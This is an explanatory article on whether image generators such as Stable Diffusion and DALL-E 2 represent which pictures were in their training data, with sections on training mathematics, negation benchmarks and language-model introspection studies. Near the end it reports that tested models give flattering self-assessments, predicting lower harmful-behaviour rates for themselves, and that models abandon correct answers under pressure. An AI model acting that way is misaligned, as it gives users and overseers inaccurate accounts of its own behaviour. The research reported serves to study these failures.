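# Do image generators represent what was in their training data?

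## How image generators are trained, and what it would mean to represent membership

Text-to-image models are neural networks that turn a written prompt into a picture. Their developers train them on very large collections of captioned images, mostly from the public web. A user can enter a prompt about the model itself, such as "show me an image from your training set", and the model will produce a picture. The picture alone does not show whether the model has any representation of what the user means or processes the words as it would any others.

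Artists want to know whether a company used their work, and privacy auditors need to find out whether a model holds pictures of people who never consented. Interpretability researchers, who study what the numbers inside a network stand for, want to know whether a network can contain information about its own training.

A *member* is an image that was in the data a given model was trained on, and a *non-member* is one that was not.

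### Captioned images from the web

The best documented collection is LAION-5B, released by the German non-profit LAION. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022, *LAION-5B*) started from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, and picked out images with alt-text, the short description a page provides for screen readers and search engines. They dropped pairs with fewer than five characters of text or less than 5 kilobytes of image data. Then they scored how well each text fitted its picture with CLIP, a pair of networks that OpenAI had trained to give matching pictures and texts similar vectors. They removed English pairs with a similarity below 0.28 and all other pairs below 0.26. This filter removed around 90% of the original 50 billion images and left 5.85 billion pairs, 2.32 billion of them in English.

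The captions are often rough. Schuhmann and colleagues print samples such as "Green Apple Chair", "sun snow dog" and "pink, japan, aesthetic image". Each record also holds an identifier, the image's web address, height and width, the similarity score, and scores for watermarks and unsafe content. The collection links to images but does not contain them, as LAION (2023) stressed when it was criticised. LAION withdrew LAION-5B in December 2023, after the Stanford Internet Observatory found links to suspected child sexual abuse material. The cleaned version that LAION (2024) announced has 5,526,641,167 pairs and adds no new data to the original, which draws on web crawls up to September 2022.

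When a list of training images is public, outsiders can search it. Willison (2022), in *Exploring 12 Million of the 2.3 Billion Images*, presents a search tool he built, in an investigation with Andy Baio, for part of the training data of Stable Diffusion, an openly released image generator. The Decoder reported on a larger search site, haveibeentrained.com, where a woman found a photograph her doctor had taken for her medical file in 2013. Both tools search the list without using the image generator.

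Even the list is an imperfect guide to membership. According to CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-1 Model Card*, the first stage of training ran for 237,000 steps on the English part of LAION-5B. If every step used the batch size on the card, 2,048 images, that stage used about 485 million images, roughly a fifth of those available. The next stage ran for 194,000 steps on 170 million high-resolution images, so at the same batch size each was used a little more than twice on average. Later versions continued training on subsets filtered for visual appeal. A small, plain picture could therefore be on the list and never have been used in training.

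Some developers in 2026 still use descendants of this data. *FullFlow* (2026) trained on its own selection of about 280,000 pairs from a curated split of the English part. Others use different data. The largest model in *MONET* (2026), which presents a new open dataset, started from a mix that was three-quarters synthetic, with captions from two other AI models in place of alt-text. For closed models, outsiders have no list of the training data, so they cannot sort members from non-members with certainty. LAION named OpenAI's DALL-E among the models whose developers do not disclose how they composed their data.

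### One image through training

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model, which means it learns to make pictures by learning to remove noise from them. *Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* (Ho, Jain and Abbeel, 2020) set out the form of the training procedure that later systems adapted.

First, an autoencoder, a network that compresses pictures and can restore them, shrinks the image. *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models* (Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues, 2021) introduced this arrangement to save computing power. In Stable Diffusion, the autoencoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into a 64-by-64 grid with four numbers at each position. Meanwhile, the *text encoder*, the network that turns a prompt into the vectors that steer image generation, does the same with the three words of the caption.

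The training software then adds noise:

$$x_t = \sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_0 + \sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}\,\epsilon$$

Here $x_0$ is the compressed picture, $\epsilon$ is a grid of random numbers of the same size, drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1, and $x_t$ is the noisy mixture. The step number $t$ is a random whole number from 1 to $T$. Each step $s$ adds noise with a small variance $\beta_s$, and $\bar\alpha_t$ is the product of the terms $(1-\beta_s)$ for steps 1 to $t$, so it lies between 0 and 1 and shrinks as $t$ grows. Ho and colleagues set $T$ to 1,000 and let $\beta_s$ rise evenly from 0.0001 to 0.02. The factor multiplying $x_0$ is then about 0.95 at step 100, 0.28 at step 500, and below 0.01 at the last step, where almost nothing but noise remains.

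The network receives the noisy mixture, the step number and the caption vectors, and it predicts the noise. Its error, or loss, is the squared difference between the prediction and the noise that the software really added:

$$L(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x_0,\,c,\,\epsilon,\,t}\left[\,\lVert \epsilon - \epsilon_\theta(x_t, t, c)\rVert^2\,\right]$$

Here $\epsilon_\theta$ is the network, $\theta$ is its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and $c$ is the caption vectors. The double bars with the exponent mean the sum of the squared differences over the whole grid, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over captioned pictures, noise draws and step numbers. The software calculates which direction of change in each weight would reduce the error, then moves the weight slightly in that direction.

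The training program then discards the image and moves on to the next batch. The image leaves only a tiny change in the weights, combined with the effects of the 2,047 other images in its batch. The network never received the image's web address or identifier, and it keeps no file. If the same image appears many times, the changes can add up until the model can produce a near copy. CompVis acknowledges some memorisation of images duplicated in the data.

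*The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) gives a formula for the prediction that minimizes this loss. It is the expected noise given the noisy image, which is the average of all the noise that could have produced that image, weighted by how likely each possibility is. To approach that average, a network needs to learn the statistics of what pictures look like. Telling members from non-members would not help, because every picture in training is a member, so a variable that marked membership would have the same value throughout training and could not reduce the error.

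This is a reason to doubt that image generators develop such a variable, but it does not prove that they do not. Networks also develop features that training does not reward. For example, a model may well predict noise more accurately on pictures it was trained on, and some internal quantity could track that difference.

### From prompt to picture

To generate a picture, the software runs the procedure backwards. It starts from pure noise, subtracts part of the noise that the network predicts, and repeats this until a clean grid remains, which the autoencoder expands into a picture. In Ho and colleagues' version, it also adds a little fresh noise at every step but the last. A *seed* is the number that fixes this random noise. The same model, settings, prompt and seed produce the same picture, so a researcher who changes only one phrase in the prompt can attribute any change in the picture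 to that phrase. But results from a single seed are weak evidence. Asthana and Belagiannis (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating Memorization in Diffusion Models Through Anisotropy of the Log-Probability*, note that near copies usually depend on particular prompts and seeds.

The user's words reach the image network only through the text encoder. Rombach and colleagues trained the encoder together with the image network, but Stable Diffusion 1 used CLIP's pretrained text encoder and kept it frozen. This is still common. The experiments in *CAPEval* (2026), for example, train only the diffusion network and keep the text encoders and autoencoder frozen. With a frozen encoder, training on pictures cannot change the vectors for the words "your training set". The image network can only learn how to respond to those vectors, using captions that contain similar words.

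Most systems then exaggerate the response. Ho and Salimans (2022), in *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance*, worked with models that draw a picture for a class label, such as a breed of dog, and removed the label at random during training, so that a single network learned to predict noise both with a label and without one. Developers of text-to-image models do the same with captions. Stable Diffusion 1.3 and 1.4 dropped 10% of them in this way, and *MONET* uses the same figure and calls the procedure standard practice. At generation time the software combines the two predictions. In the notation of *A Review on Generative AI For Text-To-Image and Image-To-Image Generation* (2025), slightly adapted, the formula is

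$$\hat\epsilon = \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing) + w\,\left[\epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,c) - \epsilon_\theta(x_t,t,\varnothing)\right]$$

where $\varnothing$ is the empty prompt, $c$ the user's prompt, $w$ the guidance weight and $\hat\epsilon$ the prediction that the software goes on to use. The square brackets hold the difference that the prompt makes. At $w=0$ the prompt has no effect, at $w=1$ the formula gives the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and above 1 it overshoots, moving further away from the unprompted prediction than the network itself would. The sample code on the Stable Diffusion card sets $w$ to 7.5. (Ho and Salimans count differently: their weight is lower by one for the same effect.) *Generative Models* (2026) lists DALL-E 2, Google's Imagen and the Stable Diffusion series among the adopters. The price of the sharper pictures is less variety.

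Guidance multiplies whatever difference the words of a prompt make to the prediction, regardless of where that difference comes from. This includes the words of a *self-referential prompt*, one that mentions the model or its training data. If "an image from your training set" yields a striking and consistent style, that shows the words moved the prediction, but it does not show that they moved it towards anything in the training set.

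Some image generators predict tokens instead of using diffusion. An autoencoder with a fixed vocabulary turns the picture into a sequence of code numbers $s_1, s_2, \ldots, s_n$, and a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models, learns to predict each code from the prompt $c$ and the codes before it. The loss is $-\sum_i \log p_\theta(s_i \mid s_1,\ldots,s_{i-1},c)$, which is small when the model gives the true codes a high probability. Rombach and colleagues treated these models as the main rivals of their own, and objected to their billions of parameters and slow sampling. A researcher can read off the probability the model assigns to a given sequence of codes, whereas a diffusion model gives only errors at many noise levels. There is no starting noise, so the seed fixes the random choice among codes. As with diffusion models, every picture used in training is a member.

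### Trace, representation and report

People who ask whether a model "knows" its training images may mean any of three things. A *membership trace* is any difference in a model's weights or behaviour caused by training on a particular image. A *membership representation* is an internal variable that separates training images from other images, across many images, and that the model uses in later computation. A *membership report* is an output that correctly indicates, on request, whether something was in the training data.

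A doormat has the trace but not the other two. Everyone who wipes their shoes on it leaves some soil, and a laboratory could compare that soil with the soil on a given pair of shoes. But nothing in the mat distinguishes people who visited from people who didn't, and the mat has no way to report who visited.

Few would dispute that training leaves some trace, since it works by changing the model's weights. In her November 2025 judgment in Getty Images' case against Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, Justice Joanna Smith of the English High Court wrote that exposure to copyright works alters the weights, but that the finished model "does not store any of those Copyright Works", as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. She also found that early versions of the model reproduced watermarks from their training pictures, according to JD Supra's *AI models trained abroad do not infringe when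 deployed in the UK*. Leave to appeal on the copyright point was granted in December 2025, as CMS reports. The watermarks are a trace of a whole class of pictures, however, while an artist or a patient wants to know about a single picture.

The clearest evidence that a model retains a trace of one picture would come from training the model twice, with and without that picture, and comparing the results. Stable Diffusion 1 took 150,000 hours of processor time by its developers' estimate, so hardly anyone can afford to do this at full scale. Auditors instead use membership inference, a statistical test applied to a finished model to infer whether a given example was in its training data. Such a test has to be evaluated on members and non-members that are alike in every other respect. For example, pictures first published in 2024 cannot be in LAION-5B, but a test that separates them from older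 pictures may only be detecting newer cameras and clothes.

Showing that a generator represents membership requires more evidence. Researchers would train a probe, a small classifier that reads the network's internal activity, and show that it separates members from non-members on pictures and kinds of pictures not used to train the probe. Success would prove only that researchers can recover the information from that activity. To show that the model uses it, they would have to alter the internal variable that carries it, keeping the prompt and seed fixed, and observe the effect on the network's later computation. They would also have to rule out properties that correlate with membership, such as fame. A variable that tracks a painting's fame will separate many members from non-members, but a model can encode a famous painting's subject and style without storing any one photograph of it.

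An image generator reports on its training data only if asking for a training image is what leads it to produce one. If a user types the caption "sun snow dog" and the original photograph comes back, the model has retained a trace of the photograph, but the user's caption pointed to it. A fair test of a model that answers only in pictures would ask for a training image without describing one, and search the training data for matches. It would then repeat the exercise on the same seeds with a *baseline prompt*, which is identical except that it doesn't mention training. Only a higher rate of matches with the first prompt would count as evidence of a report. Systems that can also answer in words need another precaution, because a sentence such as "I was trained on LAION-5B" may be true but come from text about the model, without any access to what the model retains of individual pictures. A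 better test would show such a system members and non-members one at a time, in random order, and ask whether each picture was in the training data. The non-members are needed because a model that always said "yes" would be right about every member.

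## What a caption-trained model does with a prompt about its own training data

When a user types "an image from your training set" into Stable Diffusion 1, the text encoder splits the phrase into tokens, roughly one per word, and looks up a vector for each. Its layers then mix in information from neighbouring words, so "set" gets a different vector after "training" than after "chess". At every denoising step, the image network compares each position in its grid with these vectors and adds a weighted blend of them to its calculation. How it responds to them depends on the training captions that had similar vectors.

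The network that receives the vectors treats the prompt as a caption, so the result depends on which training pictures had such words in their captions. Nothing in this chain connects the word "your" with the network itself. A person asked for a page from their diary can fetch the diary, but the network has no list of training pictures to look up and no operation for selecting one.

### Pictures of training sets

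Machine-learning articles use "training set" in captions for grids of thumbnails, scatter plots, and diagrams with an arrow from a box of data to a box marked "model". Shops use it for dumbbells, resistance bands and football cones, and "your" in a web caption usually refers to a customer. The model will therefore probably produce a dataset figure, a diagram or some sports equipment. This is a prediction, since there seems to be no documented run of the prompt. Searching LAION's captions for the phrase, with a tool such as the one Willison built, would test part of it by showing which pictures carry the phrase.

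LAION's filter probably strengthens the effect. It kept an English caption only if CLIP scored the text and the picture as similar enough, and a caption that describes what is visible passes more easily than one that records where the picture has been used. A photograph of a dog with the caption "item 4,012 of the training set" would probably fail, while a grid of thumbnails with the caption "training set" might pass. After filtering, the phrase would then appear more often with pictures that look like a training set.

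Abstract wording tends to bring up stock associations. In *Playing with DALL·E 2*, a 2022 forum post about OpenAI's generator of that year, the prompt "the concept of beauty" produced mostly women putting on make-up. There is also some statistical evidence that common wording helps a generator match the prompt. *Relations, Negations, and Numbers* (Conwell, Tawiah-Quashie and Ullman, 2024) tested DALL-E 3 on 35 prompts, such as "a potato under a spoon", and asked people which pictures matched. Prompts whose parts were more frequent in Google Books tended to get better matches (a rank correlation of 0.43). The paper suggests that the generator falls back on the arrangements most frequent in its training data. But books are a poor stand-in for captions, so the support is indirect.

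A user can sometimes get around a gap in the training data by describing what is missing. *The Infinite Index* (2022), which treats prompting as a kind of search, gives the example of a model trained without any pictures of centaurs. A prompt for a creature with a horse's body and a human torso might still work, because the model has learned the parts. Membership in the training data, however, has no visible parts to describe. A photograph used in training and an unused one taken a second later can look the same in every respect that a caption could mention.

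Asking a diffusion model for "an image from your training set" is also redundant in a loose sense, because the model produces pictures that resemble its training data whatever the prompt. With an empty prompt, it draws roughly on the whole range of that data. When there is a prompt, guidance pushes the picture away from the unprompted prediction and towards whatever the words add. At the usual guidance weights, the request should therefore give a *less* typical sample of the training data than no prompt at all.

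### The constant-label argument

So far the trouble is only that the words do not reach the right thing. There is also a reason to doubt that the right thing exists inside the network. Let $m$ be 1 for a member and 0 for a non-member. Every picture in training has $m=1$, so giving the network $m$ as an extra input would leave its best prediction, the expected noise, unchanged:

$$\mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t,t,c,m] = \mathbb{E}[\epsilon \mid x_t,t,c].$$

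The two predictions are the same, so their errors are too. The argument also applies to models that predict image tokens, because a condition that is always true cannot change the probability of the next token.

A variable that marked examples as members of the training set would be useless during training, just as a variable that marked captions as English would be useless if every caption were in English. A unit that always outputs 1 has the same effect as a fixed constant added to the next layer, so training gives no reward for building one. If such a unit arose by chance, no training example would determine its output for a non-member, because every training example is a member. An auditor's classifier differs because the auditor trains it on both members and non-members.

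If a developer added "from your training set" to every caption, the phrase would be true of every image but would not help the network tell one from another. The network could learn to ignore it, and a user who typed it would then get an ordinary picture.

One objection is that familiarity could arise as a by-product of fitting the data. This is a serious objection, as the mathematics shows. Leave captions aside and suppose the training set consists of $N$ compressed pictures $x_1,\ldots,x_N$, each equally likely to come up. The network that minimises the loss exactly would estimate the clean picture behind $x_t$ as a weighted average of the training pictures:

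$$\hat x_0 = \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i x_i, \qquad w_i \propto \exp\!\left(-\frac{\lVert x_t-\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,x_i\rVert^2}{2(1-\bar\alpha_t)}\right)$$

The weights $w_i$ add up to 1, and a training picture gets a large weight if, after the same scaling, it lies close to the noisy one. Subtracting $\sqrt{\bar\alpha_t}\,\hat x_0$ from $x_t$ and dividing by $\sqrt{1-\bar\alpha_t}$ gives the predicted noise. To calculate this, the network would have to measure the distance from its input to every training picture. Those distances make membership easy to determine at low noise, because a member lies very close to one of the training pictures and most non-members do not. So if a network could fit its data perfectly, the loss would reward calculating these distances, although it does not reward the membership label itself.

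Real networks cannot come close to this. The first stage of Stable Diffusion 1 trained on an estimated 485 million pictures. At that stage's resolution of 256 by 256 pixels, each compressed picture holds 4,096 numbers, for a total of about two trillion, roughly two thousand times the number of weights in the network. The network therefore has to learn regularities that many pictures share, though it may still fit a few pictures closely, especially those repeated often in the training data.

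Repetition also exposes a gap in the constant-label argument. Every picture in the training data is a member for the whole run, but the network has "already seen" a picture only after its first appearance. In that first stage most pictures, duplicates aside, can have come up only once, whereas in the next they came up a little more than twice on average. A network that recalled something of a returning picture would make a smaller error on it. Training could therefore favour some internal sign of strong familiarity, which would pick out heavily repeated members but give little information about a picture that came up once.

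A lower error on training images is a membership trace, because an outsider who has both the picture and the added noise can measure the difference. The network can't calculate this error during generation because it never receives the noise. The trace would count as a representation only if the network carried a related quantity and used it in later steps.

The other objection is that data sources and training stages do vary, so a network may well encode them, particularly where captions name the source. *Design Guidelines for Prompt Engineering Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2021) reports that innocuous prompts such as "girl in the style of Tumblr" produced pictures reminiscent of pornography and self-harm. The model had evidently learned to associate the website's name with a certain look. In *Can DALL·E Create New Styles?*, the essayist Gwern points to "trending on Artstation", which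 refers to a site for digital artists, as a quality that large image models learn to reproduce in general.

Like fame, a variable of this kind can be mistaken for membership in the training data. A variable for "art-site look" would tell training images from an art site apart from a news agency's images that weren't used in training, but it would not tell apart two paintings from the same art site if the developer used only one. Training stages are harder to encode because the network does not receive the stage as an input. The later versions of Stable Diffusion 1 trained on more attractive pictures, so the network could pick up attractiveness, but pictures outside the training data can be attractive too.

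### The DALL-E 2 trials of 2022

The closest thing to an experiment on self-reference comes from early users of DALL-E 2, who ran prompts for readers of the forum LessWrong in 2022. The generator returned ten pictures per prompt. In the discussion under *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*, by the user Swimmer963, a reader asked what "in the style of DALLE-2" would produce. The full prompt was "A woman riding a horse, in the style of DALLE-2". One participant said the result had a variety of styles, with red, blue, black and white as the dominant colours, and that they had no idea how to interpret it. Another reader asked whether the system could describe itself and suggested the prompt "picture of DALL-E 2". Nobody in the discussion described a result for that prompt, so it isn't evidence either way.

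A reader of *Playing with DALL·E 2* asked for "new AI system that can create realistic images" to see how the generator would handle self-reference. The author posted a couple of attempts, which the reader called "quite cool", but neither said what they showed. The author had also tried a prompt with DALL-E's name, which the service rejected as a content policy violation, although the prompt about the horse went through in the other discussion.

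One would expect mixed styles if no training pictures were captioned with the name "DALL-E 2", and OpenAI collected the training pictures before DALL-E 2 had made any. But other explanations fit the result equally well. The name may have drawn on pictures from the first DALL-E or on paintings by Salvador Dalí. It may also have had no effect, which can't be ruled out because nobody reported running "a woman riding a horse" on its own for comparison.

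Swimmer963 also tried the prompt "Screenshots from the second season of Firefly", although the television series ended after one season. The pictures had the lighting, scenery and atmosphere of *Firefly*, and a leading man who looked almost like the real actor. The generator responded to the part of the prompt that it had learned, and nothing in the pictures showed that the second season did not exist. A user who did not know the series could have taken them as evidence that a second season was in the training data.

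These are anecdotes about one retired system. No controlled study of self-referential prompts appears to have been published since, either on DALL-E 2 or on the image models of 2025 and 2026. Such a study would need matched prompts and seeds, which the 2022 trials lacked.

Gwern made a more general argument in the same year about whether DALL-E could invent a style on request. A generator learns what words mean from captioned pictures. A few captions may say something like "an unnamed new style", but surely too few to teach the skill. A new style is also unlikely to turn up by accident, because the generator tends to produce pictures that are plausible given its training data. If one did turn up, the user might not recognise it, and could not ask for it again because it would have no name.

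The prompt "an image from your training set" has a similar problem, and it is slightly worse because a new style would at least be visible. But Gwern did not rule out that the generator can produce new styles. Its internal space of possible pictures may well contain unused styles that no prompt can reach, and someone with direct access to that space might find them. Likewise, when a prompt fails to bring up training pictures, this shows only that the words do not lead to a variable for training-set membership, and the network may still have one.

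### "An image not in your training set"

The opposite request, for a picture that was not in the training data, fails for two separate reasons. The first is again the missing referent, since no picture used in training could truthfully be captioned "not in your training set". A research paper may print a row of test pictures captioned "not in the training set", meaning the training set of its own model. If a developer later adds that figure to a new generator's training data, the caption becomes false for that generator, which learns from it only what such figures look like.

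Nearly any output would satisfy a request for "an image not in your training set", because most generated pictures are not copies of anything. Elfatairy, Bravo and colleagues (2026) warn of this kind of accidental success in *NegT2IBench*, a benchmark for negated prompts. Cups rarely fly, so a generator that ignores the word "not" can still produce a correct picture of "a cup that is not flying". A new picture is therefore no evidence that the generator consulted its training set and avoided what was in it.

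The second reason is the word "not". When one of Swimmer963's readers asked DALL-E 2 for an animal with no resemblance to a cat, it could not really follow the negation. The prompt "A stop sign, spelled incorrectly" just gave stop signs. Conwell and colleagues tested the problem systematically on DALL-E 3, using six things (a knife, a potato, a spoon, a frog, a sheep and a snail). They asked for a photorealistic image of "something that is not a" potato, and likewise for the others. For each, they took the first 18 pictures, and people recruited from an online panel clicked on those that matched. DALL-E 3 normally has a language model rewrite each prompt first, so the researchers ran every request twice, once with an instruction to leave the wording alone.

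People accepted an average of 12.3% of the pictures with the plain wording and 40.7% with rewriting. Rewriting seems to have helped most when the language model replaced the unwanted object with another, such as the potato with an apple, but it did this in only about 13% of cases. In 71% of cases, it kept the negated object and suggested others beside it, and the unwanted object then often appeared along with them.

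The image models of 2025 and 2026 still have trouble with negation. Elfatairy and colleagues wrote 4,800 prompts from fixed templates, pairing "a red cup" with "a non-red cup", for example, and ran them on eleven model configurations with four pictures each. Their scoring software first checks that the cup is there, so that a model cannot pass by leaving it out. The software agreed with the majority of three human judges slightly better than a single judge agreed with the other two. Nine of the eleven configurations did worse on one negated statement than on one positive statement. For colour, average accuracy fell from 85.0% to 31.3%.

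That fall is larger than it looks, because a generator that ignored the colour word and coloured its cups at random from the benchmark's ten colours would satisfy "non-red" about nine times in ten. The models scored 31.3%, so they must be responding to "red" by producing it. In 41.5% of all failed statements, the picture showed exactly what the prompt ruled out. But accuracy for "near" and "far from" barely changed, from 45.8% to 43.2%.

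Gautam, Bharati and colleagues (2026) ran a much larger study, *T2I Models Rarely Invert Negation but Often Fail to Suppress Negated Concepts*, with 916,272 pictures from six generators. They paired each negated prompt with a positive one and used three recognition models to estimate how clearly the concept appeared in each picture. Their index is the estimate for the positive prompt minus the estimate for the negated one. It is 1 if the concept appears on request and vanishes under negation, and 0 if negation makes no difference. Three open models, including FLUX.2 and Stable Diffusion 3.5, scored at most 0.038, while OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 and Google's Gemini-2.5-Flash-Image scored about 0.09.

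Gautam and colleagues point out that a low index does not by itself prove that a model misread the negation, because the concept may have been faint in both pictures. Most pairs showed the concept too weakly to classify. It was clearly present under both prompts in 8 to 19% of pairs, depending on the model, and partly suppressed in another 9 to 25%. It almost never appeared only under the negated prompt. Conwell and colleagues' results look worse partly because "something that is not a potato" names no other object to draw. "An image not in your training set" doesn't either, so Gautam and colleagues' better figures are a poor guide to how models will handle it. They will probably produce much the same dataset grids and diagrams as they would without the "not".

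Better text encoders have not yet solved the problem with negation. Elfatairy and colleagues replaced the encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5 with NegationCLIP, a version of CLIP adapted to negation, and accuracy rose only from 14.5% to 14.9%. *Negation without Confusion* (2026) presents a method that alters the text vectors instead, with examples such as "a shirt with no sleeves". Many programs also have a separate field, the negative prompt, for unwanted content. It usually replaces the empty prompt in the guidance formula, so guidance pushes the image away from those words. Typing "training set" there would avoid the need to interpret "not", but the phrase would still not be linked to the actual training images. The generator would steer away from pictures of training sets, and its output could still be a near copy of a training image.

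### Machine-written captions and labelled AI pictures

All of this assumes captions that people wrote for web pages, but many newer models learn from captions that other AI models wrote. Conwell and colleagues report that OpenAI described more detailed and accurate synthetic data as central to the improvement in DALL-E 3. The captions in *MONET* are also machine-written.

A captioning model that receives only the picture has no information about where the picture came from. Where the web page had "sample from our training set", it might write "a brown dog on a lawn", and it would describe a dataset figure as "a grid of small photographs of animals". Phrases about training data and the names of websites should become rarer in captions. A generator trained only on such captions would have fewer examples that tie "training set" to a particular look, so its response would depend more on what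 the text encoder had learned about the words elsewhere. The results would probably be weaker and more varied than those from Stable Diffusion 1, though nobody seems to have measured the difference.

Pictures that people label as AI-made have the opposite effect, because models can learn to associate a generator's name with how its pictures look. Gwern predicted this in the discussion under *What DALL-E 2 can and cannot do*. If DALL-E 2 draws hands badly in a consistent way, and people post the results under its name, later models can learn the bad hands as a style, much as they learned Dalí's melting watches. OpenAI's watermark in the corner would make the style easier to learn. Pictures can also acquire a name later. A Stable Diffusion user found a recurring image of a creepy old woman with ruddy cheeks and called her "Loab", and discussion of her put the name next to the picture on many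 web pages.

The prompt "in the style of DALL-E 2" may work on a generator from 2026, although it seems to have meant little to DALL-E 2 itself. If it works, the generator has concept knowledge of another system's pictures, which it learned in the same way that it learned Impressionism. But a generator's original training data is complete before it produces any pictures, so unless the developer adds its outputs to later training, its own name can lead only to its predecessors or to whatever else the words resemble.

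Without labels, AI-made pictures mix with the rest of the training data. Bohacek (2023), in *Nepotistically Trained Generative Image Models Collapse*, retrained Stable Diffusion on data that included pictures it had generated. The output became badly distorted even when those pictures made up only 3% of the data, and the damage spread to prompts not used in the retraining. This distortion is a strong trace of AI-made training pictures as a class, but the user cannot tell from it which pictures were responsible. Synthetic data does not always do such harm, since the largest *MONET* model started from mostly synthetic data.

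## When a language model reads the prompt

Stable Diffusion 1 can respond to the prompt "an image from your training set" only with a picture. In a chatbot that also produces images, a language model (a network trained to predict text) reads the request first. It can then answer in text, rewrite the prompt for a separate image model, generate the picture itself, search the web, or do several of these. The source of a claim about training data depends on which of these it does.

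### Four places a claim can come from

If a user uploads a photograph and asks whether it was in the training data, a chatbot may reply in text that its training data included many photographs of this kind. It could have learned this reply from articles about image generators or from examples its developer wrote, or it could be following instructions that the developer adds to every conversation. For instance, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* states that two of the company's image models learned from diverse datasets, including "information that is publicly available on the internet". Any company's chatbot could repeat this if the card were in its training data. The statement would be just as true if the user had uploaded a different photograph, so it gives no information about this one.

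Rewriting is harder to notice. According to OpenAI's developer documentation, a general-purpose model such as GPT-5.5 automatically revises the prompt when it uses the image generation tool, and developers can read the new version in the `revised_prompt` field. If a user asks for a training image, the language model might write "a slightly blurred snapshot of a golden retriever on a suburban lawn". The image model would produce an image much like an amateur photograph from the web, and the user might take it for a training picture. But the dog and the lawn would reflect what the language model had learned about typical training data, and the image model might never receive the words "training set".

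Rewriting also spoils comparisons between prompts. If a tester removes the mention of training data, the language model may also change the subject and the lighting, so the tester can't attribute the difference between the two pictures to that one phrase. The effect can be large, as it was in Conwell and colleagues' negation test. A tester should save the revised prompt with every picture. OpenAI recommends its Image API, a more direct option, for producing a single picture from one prompt.

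It is also unclear whose training data "your" refers to. When GPT-5.5 calls one of OpenAI's GPT Image models, one model writes the answer and another produces the picture. Even a perfectly accurate account from GPT-5.5 of its own training data would not show which pictures the image model had learned from.

A single network can produce both text and images if it predicts image tokens in the same way as words. Training on a photograph then changes the same weights that later produce sentences about it, so it could in principle influence the network's answer about whether the photograph was in its training data. But ordinary training doesn't reward the network for making that connection, because every example it sees is in the training data. Users also can't tell from a smooth conversation whether a tool uses a single network, since OpenAI's tool gives the same impression with two models.

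Web search causes a different problem, because a picture in the output may come from the search and not from training. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes a thinking mode that can use live search results when generating images. Google's Nano Banana Pro can also search while it works on a picture, according to The Decoder's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 is a breakthrough that could fundamentally reshape graphic generation*. Asked for a picture from LAION-5B, such a system could find a page of samples and closely copy one, even if the image model had never trained on it. Anyone who looks for training images in the output therefore has to switch search off first.

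### What language models can report about themselves

A chatbot's answer would deserve more trust if language models were generally good at describing themselves. Researchers test this by comparing a model's predictions about itself with another model's predictions about it. Checking whether a self-description is accurate isn't enough, because the same description might fit any similar model.

Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024), in *Looking Inward*, trained models to answer questions such as "What would be the second character of your response?" about prompts they had not yet answered. Llama 3.1 70B, an open model from Meta, predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5% of the time. OpenAI's GPT-4o, trained on the same examples of Llama's behaviour, predicted it correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted its own behaviour more accurately than Llama did (49.4% against 36.6%). Training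 on more examples did not close the gap.

The ability was narrow, however. GPT-4o scored 32.6% on itself before the special training. Even after such training, models could not beat simple guessing on questions about long answers, such as the name of the main character in a story they would write. GPT-4o was also slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user challenged it.

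There is another explanation for the advantage. Llama and GPT-4o differ in many ways, and a model's answers may fit its own behaviour best simply because no other model resembles it so closely. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this. They used 21 open models with between 1.5 and 405 billion weights, including near twins that differed only in their random starting weights. For two sentences $S_1$ and $S_2$, one grammatical and one not, they measured each model's direct preference:

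$$\Delta_{\text{direct}} = \log P(S_1) - \log P(S_2)$$

Here $P$ is the probability the model assigns to the sentence. They then asked the model which sentence was better, or whether each was acceptable, and calculated a second preference, $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$, from the probabilities of the possible answers. If a model can introspect, its $\Delta_{\text{meta}}$ should follow its own $\Delta_{\text{direct}}$ more closely than that of a nearly identical model.

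On the 294 sentence pairs where the models disagreed enough to be informative, the correlation between the two preferences never exceeded 0.25, even within one model. Models also had no advantage in predicting themselves once the researchers controlled for similarity between models. The result was the same when they asked which of two words better continued a text. The models mostly answered the grammar questions correctly, so misunderstanding the questions cannot fully explain the result. But Song and colleagues tested only open models without special training, so their results do not rule out introspection in other models.

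In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) tested twelve models, including newer commercial ones such as GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured behaviour in nine evaluations. One recorded how often a model abandons a correct answer under pressure in each of many school and university subjects. They then checked how well various predictions tracked the differences in behaviour between subjects or situations.

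| Source of the prediction | Average correlation with the model's behaviour |
|---|---|
| The model about itself, from a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model about itself, with the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model about "capable AI agents in general", with the same questions | 0.28 |
| Other models about themselves, with the same questions, averaged | 0.35 |
| Other models' measured behaviour, averaged | 0.53 |

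The 0.35 figure somewhat exaggerates the advantage of other models, because averaging several answers removes noise. When Blandfort and Pawar made the comparison without averaging, a model's answers correlated at 0.27 with its own behaviour and at 0.25 with another model's, so almost everything useful in its answers was general knowledge about AI assistants. The larger commercial models did not do detectably better.

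Models also gave more flattering answers to questions about "you". They predicted rates of harmful behaviour about 15 percentage points lower for themselves than for AI agents in general. The same bias might affect a chatbot's assurance that it did not learn from an artist's work, though these results don't show that it extends to questions about training data.

Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues (2026), in *Me, Myself, and π*, report evidence in the other direction. Their tasks included predicting a particular word of a reply and working out which of five similar questions had led to a given answer. Without special training, models predicted themselves better on average than other models predicted them, a statistically significant difference (p = 0.021). But the other models were not nearly identical to the ones they predicted, so each model's greater similarity to itself could again explain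 some of the advantage.

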